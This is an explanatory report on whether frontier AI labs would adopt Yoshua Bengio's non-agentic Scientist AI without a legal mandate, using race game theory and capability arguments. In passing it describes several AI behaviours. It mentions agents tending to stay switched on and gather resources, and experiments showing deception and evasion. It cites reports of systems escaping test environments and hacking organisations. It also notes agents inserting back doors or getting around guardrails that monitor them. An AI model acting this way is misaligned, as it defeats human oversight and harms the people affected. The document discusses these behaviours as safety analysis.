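# Would frontier AI companies adopt non-agentic "Scientist AI" without a legal mandate?

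## What Scientist AI is and what adopting it would mean

Scientist AI is a proposed design for a powerful AI system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the 2018 Turing Award, proposed it with twelve co-authors in February 2025, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, is now trying to build it. The group presents it as a safer path than the one taken by the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies are called frontier developers, or labs, because they train the most capable general models. They are investing heavily in agents, AI systems that plan and take actions over many steps to reach a goal. According to *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy* (Booth, 2025), the companies want to create virtual employees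 that can do practically any job a human can. The industry calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI), though each company defines the term differently.

Bengio worries that people could lose control of AI agents. Nobody yet knows how to specify an agent's goals precisely enough to rule out unwanted behaviour. Training may also produce unintended tendencies to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. When Booth wrote in June 2025, the evidence of deception and evasion came almost entirely from contrived experiments. But by October 2026 the news agency AFP was reporting, in Boursorama's *IA* (2026), that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations.

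### One drug search, done two ways

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as something that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. Suppose a team wants a drug candidate, a molecule worth taking into trials against some disease. The team gives an agent this goal, a budget, and access to the databases and the laboratory's ordering system. The agent searches the literature, picks forty compounds, orders tests on them, reads the results, drops the family of compounds that failed and orders a second round. It may do all this before reporting anything to the chemists.

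A non-agentic system answers questions or makes predictions and has no goals in the world. The same team gives it the same literature and data, then asks how probable it is that a compound binds to the target or damages the liver, and which of six experiments would best separate the two leading explanations. The system returns probabilities and proposes experiments. The chemists choose what to make, run the tests, and add the results to the data before they ask again. Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of research as a cycle from data to competing theories to an informative experiment and back to data, with people performing or simulating the experiments.

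Both routes can lead to the same molecule, but the second is slower because each cycle has to wait for a person. A customer paying to have the work done overnight will notice the delay. Much of the disagreement about adoption is about how much that delay matters.

Bengio and colleagues break agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Bengio and colleagues claim that the danger of losing control requires all three pillars, so removing any one would prevent most of it. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, drops the goal-directedness, and limits the affordances to a single action, giving a probability.

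By this standard, an ordinary chatbot counts as agentic even if it only answers questions. In this account, a model trained only to predict human text has no goals, but later training that rewards it for answers people rate highly usually gives it some. A lab therefore could not claim to have adopted Scientist AI by removing the web browser and code tools from an existing model. A user can also turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and telling it what happened.

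### How the design is supposed to work

Scientist AI has two parts. The first is a world model, which proposes theories: sets of cause-and-effect statements that could explain the observed data. Each theory gets a weight, which depends on how well it predicts the data and on how short it is. Every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior weight, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely at the outset. The second part is an inference machine, which takes a question and returns the probability of an answer by averaging over the theories:

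P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, T) × P(T | D)

Here *x* is the question with its context, *y* is a possible answer, *D* is the data, and the sum runs over theories *T*. Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum.

A hypothetical example shows why the averaging matters. Suppose two theories of how a compound works both fit the data. One has a weight of 0.6 and implies a 5 per cent chance of liver damage; the other has a weight of 0.4 and implies a 50 per cent chance. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 23 per cent. With ordinary training, a network could settle on either theory if both fit equally well, and if it settled on the first, it would report 5 per cent.

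The system also treats a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody made a claim, and separately estimates whether the claim is true. In his launch statement, *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the system to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, whose core is the Predictor. "Disinterested" means that no step of the Predictor's training rewards it for the effects its answers have on the world.

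The full Scientist AI is still a research plan, so a lab could not adopt a finished system today. The 2026 paper gives proofs that hold under stated assumptions, but for the step that sorts raw text into claims and facts, it gives requirements rather than a finished algorithm. As of the 2025 paper, researchers had tried the underlying inference methods only on narrow theories, with networks much smaller than frontier models. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026 for the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, mentions critics who think Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because frontier capabilities move so fast and cost so much to match.

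### Three intended uses

The 2025 paper lists three uses for Scientist AI, including as a tool for scientists, as in the drug example. It could also help people build more advanced AI safely. Researchers would ask it whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to design one. Bengio and colleagues prefer a predictor for this because an untrusted agent might propose code with back doors that its human reviewers miss.

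The remaining use is as a guardrail, a separate system that estimates the harm of an agent's proposed action and can block it. Suppose the drug-hunting agent tries to order the synthesis of a new compound. Since safety rules are usually vague, the guardrail works out the plausible readings of the rule that applies. It then estimates the probability that the order violates at least one of those readings, and blocks the order if the probability is above a threshold.

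The 2026 version estimates the odds of harm if an action goes ahead and if it doesn't, and withholds approval when the difference between the logarithms of those odds exceeds a threshold. If the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 without the action and 1 in 100 with it, the threshold applies to the roughly tenfold rise in the odds. An agent could therefore keep working in an already dangerous setting if its own actions added little to the danger.

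Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way around it. Guarding a frontier agent would then take something close to a second frontier model, which would add to the cost. In the short term, they would settle for fine-tuning an existing language model to estimate risk, which they admit is "not perfectly reliable". A lab could do that with its own models and staff, without waiting for Scientist AI.

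### Who is building it

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with 15 staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). BetaKit reports that he made it a nonprofit to insulate the work from market and government pressures. Donors had given more than US$35 million by August 2025 (LawZero, 2025). On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, which LawZero (2026) plans to spend on researchers, a Berlin office and its own computing infrastructure in Canada. By comparison, Booth put the tech giants' AI spending in 2024 alone at roughly US$200 billion.

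### What "adopting" it could mean

A lab could take up Scientist AI in three quite different ways, and a prediction about one tells us little about the others.

Adoption as replacement means that the lab stops building general agents and builds non-agentic systems instead. The drug company would get the question-answering tool from that lab, but no agent. Bengio and colleagues argue for this change when they ask developers to focus on general AI systems that are not "fully-formed agents". It is also the expensive kind of adoption, because the lab gives up the revenue from agents and any abilities that a predictor lacks. The capability cost is the difference in performance or revenue between the safer design and the one the lab would otherwise build.

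If a lab adopts Scientist AI as a component, it keeps its agents and adds a Scientist AI guardrail to screen their actions. The drug agent still runs overnight, but the guardrail checks each order first. The guardrail requires extra computation, causes some delay, and blocks some harmless actions by mistake. The size of these drawbacks depends heavily on whether the guardrail really has to be as capable as the agent.

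A lab could adopt Scientist AI as a separate product, selling a non-agentic tool alongside its agents and letting customers such as chemists choose between them. Because the agents would run exactly as before, the lab would give up almost nothing, and the danger that prompted the proposal would remain almost unchanged. Headlines might well report that the lab had adopted Scientist AI, but that would be true only in this limited sense.

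Using Scientist AI to design more advanced AI does not fit neatly into any of these. If a lab gave it research work that agents now do, the lab would be replacing agents internally while still selling them to customers. Bengio cares a good deal about this case. Wiblin reports that Bengio finds it absurd to race to get today's untrustworthy models to design their successors, as the leading companies are trying to do.

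LawZero does not insist that Scientist AI replace today's frontier models. Its September 2026 announcement lists guardrails for those models as the first benefit, followed by scientific breakthroughs, and BetaKit summarized the idea as an AI babysitter for other AIs. The order of a list in a press release is weak evidence of strategy, but it fits what Bengio told Booth in 2025, that he hoped to help make other developers' highly autonomous systems safe.

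### What counts as a legal mandate

A legal mandate here means a binding rule that forbids or restricts agents or requires a non-agentic design. A workable test is whether the rule bars a company from continuing to sell its agent unchanged to anyone who wants it.

Liability, insurance and government purchasing terms all fail that test, although each can cost a company money. A company can pay damages or a higher insurance premium and keep its agent on the market, and if a government agency will buy only non-agentic systems, the company can still sell to other customers. Some of these pressures rest on statutes, but strict liability, for example, only requires a maker to pay for harm whether or not it was careless. It doesn't prohibit any agents. Voluntary promises are weaker still. The code of conduct that American tech companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is non-binding,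 and AFP describes it as a substitute for the regulation that the Trump administration wants to avoid.

A mandate can also cover only one kind of adoption. A binding rule that every high-risk action by an agent must pass an independent check would compel labs to add a guardrail, but it would not push them to replace their agents with Scientist AI. The guardrail would not have to be Scientist AI either, unless the rule specified that design.

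Bengio and his colleagues, who proposed Scientist AI, describe the labs as caught in a competition in which each takes risks to stay ahead although all may lose. They see global coordination as the only way out and never suggested that a good design would be enough. They hope that a safe way to get many of the benefits of AI would make regulation easier to agree on. Bengio also told Booth that regulation would be needed to make sure safe practices are adopted. In an October 2026 open letter, he urged lab employees who put safety first to leave, which suggests that he does not expect the labs to change course by themselves (Bengio, 2026).

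### Four positions

The first position is that labs will adopt Scientist AI only if the law requires it, because a lab that gave up agents on its own would lose customers and investors to rivals that kept them. The second is that labs will switch if the design is competitive. Support for this comes from Bengio, who told 80,000 Hours that making a model honest is a matter of changing how it is trained, and who has since worked on building a capable agent around the same predictor. The third is that labs will keep their agents and add Scientist AI as a guardrail, since preventing costly accidents protects the business that agents bring in. The fourth is that developers can make agents safe enough and should build them, because the benefits that executives such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expect from AGI, including cures for disease, are too large to delay for a design that leaves all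 action to people.

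## The case that companies will not give up agents unless the law requires it

Much of the case that labs will not replace agents with Scientist AI unless the law requires it comes from the people who proposed Scientist AI. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues list what drives developers toward agentic systems that could outperform humans. The obvious driver is profit. Private capital pays for most AI research, and the paper cites an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that human-level AI would have a present value of around 10 quadrillion US dollars. It would be unwise to rely on that figure, but even a thousandth of it would be about fifty times what the tech giants spent on AI in 2024.

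National security also pushes toward agents, because governments that might otherwise restrain the companies want the military advantage for themselves. Bengio and colleagues also point to motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what suits us. A developer who concluded that agents were too dangerous would have to give up money, influence and a flattering view of their own work, so many will find reasons to avoid that conclusion. Competition also selects for more autonomous systems. The paper compares the situation to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when both superpowers risked nuclear war for a strategic advantage.

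A safer design addresses only part of this list. It might reduce the profit a lab gives up, but it would not change what defence ministries want.

In his letter of October 2026 to lab employees, Bengio applies a similar analysis to chief executives. He grants that they face real constraints from shareholders, the profit motive and the race they believe they are in. The American labs argue that China must not be first to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors. Each lab also claims that it must beat the other American labs, because only it would deploy the result morally. Bengio rejects these arguments, but he thinks executives act on them, which matters more for predicting what labs will do. He cites as a precedent the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American offer to place the atomic bomb under international control, which collapsed within a year because neither side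 would leave the race first. He also doubts that sufficient regulation will come in time, even though the companies ask for it.

The letter is a recruiting appeal from the head of a rival project, so its description of the labs should be discounted somewhat. But Bengio also quotes Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 and described "almost resignation" among colleagues who took the race as given. The shareholder constraint has probably tightened since. In November, CBS News reported that Anthropic had become the first AI lab to go public (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, 2026).

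Researchers have repeatedly proposed "oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. Critics on AI safety forums argue that it has never got far because people see money and power in making systems more agentic. They also doubt that arms control is a useful model, because a warhead in a silo earns nothing. An agent would make money every day it ran, so its owner would lose more by giving it up. The history is suggestive but not conclusive, since nobody has yet built an oracle good enough to test whether customers would choose it.

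### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known formal model of the AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

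A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on enmity, *e*. At *e* = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins. When no team knows anyone's capability, its own included, the teams settle at a point where none can gain by changing its choice alone:

safety = μ / (e × n)

If the ratio exceeds 1, they choose complete safety. *n* is the number of teams and μ is the range of capability. When μ is large, skill decides the race and teams gain little by cutting corners.

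With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is also one half. With five teams under the same conditions, the risk is 80 per cent. If the enmity between two teams is halved, they choose complete safety and the risk falls to zero. If two teams at full enmity know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions.

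If giving up agents counts as a precaution, the model implies that a few hostile labs of similar ability will not take it. For such cases, Armstrong and colleagues advise steering research toward approaches in which taking risks brings little benefit. Scientist AI would be such an approach only if agents had little advantage over it.

However, the model makes strong assumptions, including a single race with a single prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it also gives every firm the same payoff of zero after a disaster. Actual labs sell competing products, and a lab that falls a few months behind can stay in business.

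### A race without a finish line

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that even if AI development is a perpetual race to stay ahead, companies would underinvest in safety if being first brought at least a moderate advantage. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote it. They concede that being first may not bring such an advantage, since late entrants can copy the leader and wait for the rules to become clear. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they regard as a worst case and do not find plausible.

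Askell and colleagues' evidence from older industries suggests that law matters. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces together make safety failures expensive for the firm that causes them. They also compare two self-regulation schemes. Observers generally rate the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, possibly because the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose sanctions.

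They model the race with a table in which each of two companies either cooperates, by developing responsibly, or defects. The same table works for the choice between agents and non-agentic systems. The numbers here are invented, and only their order and rough spacing matter.

Suppose two labs each choose one design. If both build agents, each earns 10. If both build non-agentic systems, each earns 8, because customers pay less for a system that leaves the work to them. If they choose differently, the lab with agents takes much of the other's business and earns 14, while the other earns 3. Each lab's agent also carries a 1 per cent chance of causing harm worth 2,000, an expected harm of 20. The maker pays a share *s* of that harm and outsiders bear the rest, so the maker expects to pay *c* = 20*s*. Each cell gives the lab's own payoff:

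| | Rival builds agents | Rival builds non-agentic systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab builds agents** | 10 − c | 14 − c |
| **Lab builds non-agentic systems** | 3 | 8 |

The result depends on how much of the harm the maker pays for:

| Expected payment, c | Share of harm, s | What each lab does | What both labs would prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Under 10% | Builds agents, whatever the rival does | Both build agents |
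| 2 to 6 | 10% to 30% | Builds agents, whatever the rival does | Both hold back |
| 6 to 7 | 30% to 35% | Does what it expects the rival to do | Both hold back |
| Above 7 | Over 35% | Holds back, whatever the rival does | Both hold back |

When *c* is 1, each lab earns 9 with agents and would earn 8 without them, so the labs have no reason to agree to give agents up and would resist a law against them. Together they gain 2 from agents, while outsiders bear an expected harm of 38. This harm is an externality, which the labs ignore when they decide. The example leaves out the value of agents to customers, which could offset some of the harm.

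When *c* is 4, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 6 if both build agents and 8 if neither does, so both would welcome a binding agreement. But each lab earns more by building agents whatever its rival does. It earns 10 rather than 8 if the rival holds back, and 6 rather than 3 if the rival builds them, so neither will hold back on its own. A mandate would leave each lab 2 better off, which could be one reason companies keep building agents while asking for regulation. Their requests are weak evidence of such a dilemma, because a company gives up little by asking for rules, and the rules it wants may be much milder than a ban on agents.

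When *c* is 6.5 and its rival holds back, a lab earns 8 by also holding back and 7.5 by building agents. If the rival builds agents, the lab earns 3.5 by building them too and 3 by holding back. Each lab therefore does best to match its rival, so both holding back and both building agents are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on trust. A lab does better to hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above 7 − *c*, which here is 50 per cent. When *c* is above 7, trust no longer matters, because the lab's expected accident costs exceed anything that agents can add to its earnings.

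*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a similar game. The unsafe choice earns each player more in every round, and two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones as long as nothing goes wrong. Over a whole race, two safe players earn 59 each on average, while two unsafe players each earn 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so two unsafe players do worse only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent. As the title indicates, players who fell behind became more willing to take that risk.

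### When rivals can see each other

Labs choose again every few months and can respond to what rivals did last time. Suppose both hold back on the understanding that if either builds agents, both will do so from then on. At *c* = 4, a lab that breaks the understanding earns 10 once and 6 in every later round, instead of 8 in every round. Holding back is more profitable if the lab values next round's profit at least half as much as this round's. At *c* = 3 it must value next round's profit at least three quarters as much, and at *c* = 2 no amount of patience is enough. So even without a law, repeated choices can lead both labs to hold back in some cases where a single round would end badly.

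In September 2026 the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia published a fuller version of this idea in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two profit-maximising firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. The firms race when the risk is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. In between, either pattern can sustain itself.

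The boundaries depend on three rates: how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit (α), how fast a rival's progress lowers it (β), and how fast safety advances relative to a firm's top speed (*g*). Racing is the only stable pattern of the two if the effective disaster rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), and it stops being stable above (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, those cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one example with a rate of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, about 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would get from racing at once, and that difference is enough to make it race.

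Secrecy weakens restraint because a firm profits from cheating for longer if it can develop a model internally for some time before its rival finds out. In the two-lab example at *c* = 4, if a breach goes unnoticed for one extra round, each lab must value next round's profit at 71 per cent or more of this round's for restraint to hold, up from 50 per cent.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that can stop only once, and permanently. It opens with the World Economic Forum of January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both answers fit the part of the payoff table where labs want mutual restraint but cannot reach it. In the paper's model, firms can race until disaster if they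 suspect that a rival will never stop and they learn of its decisions late. With somewhat more trust, they may either stop immediately or race to ruin. Faster detection does not always help, since it can tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop.

In these models, self-interested firms can restrain themselves without a mandate, which counts against the first position. But the models are about speed, and two labs that both slow down may still be building agents. The firms also restrain themselves only if they expect a disaster to destroy their own profits. In the example, each lab bears only the losses from its own agent's accidents. If a rival's accidents hurt it too, both labs would want an agreement at a lower *c*, but neither would have more reason to stop alone.

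### What two labs and fixed numbers leave out

Agreement gets harder as the number of labs grows. If each lab holds back only when it expects every rival to, and each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, a lab with one rival can be 90 per cent confident that all its rivals will hold back. A lab with nine rivals can be only 39 per cent confident. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed. The same paper divides the incentive to race into impatience about future profit, harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. A law that makes firms pay for harm deals only with the second.

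Rivals abroad are a serious problem for the first position because they also weaken its remedy, a legal mandate. Suppose the second lab is in a country that makes it pay nothing for accidents. It will always build agents, so the home lab will hold back only if *c* is above 7, and no amount of trust will change its choice when *c* is between 6 and 7. If the home country bans agents, the home lab's payoff falls to 3, which gives its lobbyists a strong argument against the ban. Bengio told AFP in September 2026, in an interview that La Gazette France published as *"On perd le contrôle", met en garde le pionnier de l'IA*, that the same rules must apply to every company in a country, above all in the United States, where the main developers are. That would solve the problem among American labs, but it would not bind a Chinese lab, which is why he also calls for treaties.

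The 1 per cent chance of harm is also a guess, and labs will make different guesses. A lab that puts the chance at 0.1 per cent expects harm of 2, so *c* would be only 2 even if the lab had to pay for all of the harm, and it would keep its agents. A lab that puts the chance at 3 per cent would hold back on its own if it had to pay for only 12 per cent of the damage. Motivated reasoning can therefore make a liability rule ineffective by leading executives to believe that accidents are unlikely.

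Rivals may also react in ways that a fixed table cannot show. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the race as a prisoner's dilemma but argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, mainly because the prize may be smaller than racers think, haste raises the chance of catastrophe, and racing makes opponents more likely to race. The last point matters most in the example. If the rival builds agents only because the lab does, the lab is choosing between 10 − *c* and 8, and it should hold back once *c* exceeds 2. This argument is weak for labs that already have several rivals building agents, since their own restraint would come too late to prevent the race.

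### Which number each policy would change

Liability raises *s*, the share of harm that the maker pays. A lab would hold back alone only if its share passed 35 per cent, but it cannot pay more than it has. If it could pay only 500 of the 2,000, its share would stop at 25 per cent and *c* at 5, leaving both labs in the prisoner's dilemma. Compulsory insurance could raise that limit by replacing a rare loss that the lab could not pay with a regular premium. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concedes that nobody can enforce a liability claim after an existential disaster, but argues that the rule would still be a deterrent.

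That paper pairs liability with sharing the prize, which lowers the 14 that a lone builder of agents can earn. If a profit-sharing rule cut it to 11, a lab with a non-agentic rival would hold back once *c* passed 3, but a lab whose rival had agents would still hold back only once *c* passed 7. Sharing the prize therefore makes mutual restraint much easier to maintain, but it doesn't help start it when rivals already have agents.

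Government purchasing raises the payoffs of 3 and 8. If public contracts brought an extra 2 to any lab that sold only non-agentic systems, labs would begin to hold back together at *c* = 4 and alone at *c* = 5. This works only if the contracts exclude labs that sell any agents. If an agency just buys a non-agentic product, a lab that also sells agents can win the same contract, so the extra 2 goes to every lab and changes no decisions.

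A better predictor would raise the same two numbers, so it matters a lot whether agents outperform tools. At *c* = 0, a lab whose rival has agents would give up its own only if it earned more than 10 from a non-agentic system.

A fine for building agents works like a higher *c*, except that a lab pays it whether or not an accident happens. A ban that binds both labs removes the top row of the table and leaves each lab with 8. Of these measures, only the ban works regardless of the other numbers.

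### How far the argument reaches

Even in this example, "only if the law requires it" is too strong, because labs would replace their agents without a mandate if they had to pay for enough of the harm or if the non-agentic product were good enough. The example supports a narrower claim: a lab has no reason to replace its agents on its own while it pays for little of the harm and its rival would take most of the customers. How strongly it supports that claim depends on whether the real fall is as steep as the assumed one from 10 to 3, and nobody has measured that.

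The argument also barely applies to other ways of adopting Scientist AI. A lab that sells a non-agentic tool alongside its agents keeps all the payoffs in the top row and adds whatever the tool earns, so it faces no dilemma and doesn't need a law to make it do this.

Suppose a guardrail costs the lab 1 and halves the chance of harm, so that the expected payment falls from *c* to *c*/2. The guardrail is worth adding once *c* is above 2, which means the lab bears more than 10 per cent of the harm. The saving is the same whether or not the rival uses agents. With a guardrail in place, agents earn 9 − *c*/2 against a rival with agents and 13 − *c*/2 against a rival without them. A lab would then replace its agents only if it bore 50 to 60 per cent of the harm, compared with 30 to 35 per cent without a guardrail. The halving is an assumption, but if guardrails work at all, moderate liability would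 lead labs to add them and keep their agents.

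## The case that companies would switch if the design could compete

The argument for a mandate assumes that a lab would lose most of its customers if it gave up agents. Bengio thinks a lab could adopt a safe design without losing nearly that many. In an interview with 80,000 Hours on 16 April 2026, he said the labs are racing partly because they have no method that would keep them competitive and also give them strong assurance of safety. If they had one, he said, most would use it because it would be to their commercial advantage. The interviewer replied that this depended on the cost, and Bengio agreed.

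### What would change in training

Bengio says that to build Scientist AI, labs would change only how they present the training data and the objective they train toward. They would keep the same raw text, type of neural network and optimisation method. Scientist AI could also use any future improvements in giving models memory or letting them keep learning after release. Bengio therefore doesn't expect its cost to differ much from an ordinary model's.

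However, a lab could not reuse the models it has already paid for, though it could keep its data, code and hardware. The mathematical guarantees apply only if the lab trains from scratch, and Bengio and colleagues specify in their 2026 paper that the Predictor does not start from an existing language model.

Running costs are also uncertain. On a hard question, a second model called the Explainer proposes several sets of intermediate statements that might be relevant to the answer. The Predictor estimates how likely those statements are, and the system averages the results. Each extra set takes more computation, though today's chatbots also use a lot of computation when they reason at length.

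Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model of the same size. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but nothing in their training makes the steps support the conclusion. Scientist AI would have to break its reasoning into statements and give each a probability, so a reader could check the steps as in a proof.

He also cites research, some of it his own, which found that models perform better in new conditions when they capture cause and effect. Suppose hospital records show that patients on a certain drug die more often, because doctors give it only to the sickest. If doctors start giving the drug to mild cases, a model that learned only the correlation will make bad predictions, while one that learned why doctors prescribed it will not. These findings are a good reason to try the design, but they come from other systems.

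Some customers might find Scientist AI less useful because, in subjects with few established facts, such as geopolitics, it may keep returning probabilities far from 0 and 1. Bengio wants this caution, especially when safety is at stake, but a customer facing a deadline may prefer a rival's confident answer.

### Why the labs have not tried it

Wiblin objected that if Scientist AI were likely to be more capable, the companies would already be putting money and people into it. Bengio replied that he didn't think they understood it, and that this was partly his fault because he had not yet published the mathematics. He also said that people inside the leading companies had told him they have the money to try a different recipe, but competition is so fierce that all their attention goes to small changes in the current one.

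The first part of this reply was out of date by 2 July, when LawZero published the theory. The part about attention is harder to check, and it weakens Bengio's own case, because labs too busy to notice a promising idea may also be too busy to notice good results. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he shares this concern, so even he doesn't expect a better design to spread on its merits alone. He wants to give the labs evidence they can't ignore. He also hopes that a worried public will push governments toward incentives such as liability, which could make investment in safety profitable even in the short term.

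Wiblin's objection is most convincing for cheap experiments. Fine-tuning an existing model toward the new objective would cost a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run does, so a lab that saw even a one-in-twenty chance of a more capable model would presumably try it. Because labs keep much of their research private, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lab has overlooked the idea or tried something similar and dropped it.

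Wiblin also suggested that the bet looks better to a company that is far behind, since it has less to lose. If OpenAI or Anthropic moved a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI and the project failed, it would fall behind its main competitor.

A trailing lab can have more reason than a leading one to try Scientist AI, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the project has a 10 per cent chance of success. A leading lab has a 60 per cent chance of staying in front if it ignores Scientist AI, 50 per cent if it tries and fails, and 90 per cent if it tries and succeeds. Trying lowers its overall chance to 54 per cent, so it should not try. A trailing lab has a 3 per cent chance of taking the lead if it ignores Scientist AI, 2 per cent if it tries and fails, and 50 per cent if it tries and succeeds. Trying more than doubles its overall chance, to almost 7 per cent.

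Bengio called the idea plausible, but neither he nor Wiblin could name a company that fits. A trailing lab would also need billions of dollars for a full-scale model. Because LawZero publishes its theory, the leaders could copy a successful design. That would help the design spread, but it would also shorten the trailing lab's advantage and so reduce its reason to go first. The race experiment described earlier also suggests that being behind does not make a company favour safety.

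Bengio would rather see a coalition of governments make the bet. Middle powers such as Canada, Britain and Australia can't match the biggest labs using the same method, but they might overtake them with a different one, and reliable AI would give these countries something to trade in international negotiations. Canada and Germany have since funded LawZero, a small step in this direction. Such a coalition would be a new competitor for the labs, and its success might persuade them to copy the design. The coalition's own work on the design would not count as adoption by a lab.

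### Can a predictor keep up with an agent?

The best-known argument that a non-agentic design cannot compete is the essayist Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In the essay, a "tool AI" is one that only gives people information, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route.

Part of the argument is about speed. If a person takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the system's speed. As the rest of the system gets faster, a larger share of the delay comes from the person, and the gain from removing them grows.

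The size of the gain depends on the work. If each cycle of the drug search takes one day of computing, two days of laboratory tests and one day for the chemists to decide, an agent that made the chemists' decisions instantly would save a quarter of the time. If a programmer takes an hour to review each code change that a computer writes and tests in five minutes, removing the programmer would make the cycle 13 times faster. It would therefore be much harder for a predictor to compete in software than in chemistry.

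Gwern also doubts that people would keep contributing much besides delay. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the program propose moves and picked among them. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern concludes that the market will favour agents unless they are considerably worse, although regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow their adoption.

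Fear of unreliable agents could give Scientist AI a market even if it were somewhat less capable. When 80,000 Hours suggested banks and the military as customers with this concern, Bengio agreed that early versions would probably go to such customers, though he doesn't think Scientist AI will really be less capable.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always just answer the question without acting, so given enough training data to learn when to do this, it should do at least as well as a tool. It can also choose what to learn from. If an image classifier has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat, another dog will teach it almost nothing, so a system that can choose its own data will request photographs of cats.

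A system that picks its own examples can need far fewer of them. In one textbook problem, the number it needs to reach an error rate of ε grows with log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε for a system that takes random examples. For an error rate of 1 per cent, that is roughly 5 examples instead of 100, ignoring constants. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did something similar on a larger scale. It reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself, which took it into positions that no person had shown it.

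Scientist AI could use more of these advantages than the word "tool" suggests. Gwern counts many things as actions, including attention, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, and the automatic choice of training settings. Bengio doesn't object to any of these. He would use the same networks as everyone else, but he rules out rewarding a model for the effects of its answers on the world. Some readers of Gwern's essay also argue that picking training examples is very far from acting autonomously.

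Choosing experiments is harder to classify. The Predictor can recommend the most informative one, as in the drug search, but Bengio and colleagues don't allow the consequences of its answers to feed back into the same training run. The results can only be added to the dataset for a later run. A rival's agent could learn from thousands of its own attempts within a single run. How much this restriction matters depends on how often a lab can afford to retrain, and Bengio hopes that research on continual learning will help.

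Practical skill poses a similar problem. The interviewer pointed out that a year or two earlier, models knew a huge amount but struggled to use a web page, and that labs had to do a lot of extra training to fix this. Bengio answered that the Predictor could learn from records of what any agent, including one unlike itself, did and what happened next.

This would work best where good records exist. The best records of difficult computer work probably come from the labs' own agents, and the labs have little reason to share them with LawZero. A lab that adopted the design would have its own records. Whether anyone could go beyond the records, as AlphaGo did, depends on how well the Predictor judges untried actions. Neither Gwern's argument nor Bengio's can settle that without an experiment.

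### What the 2026 paper shows about accuracy and safety

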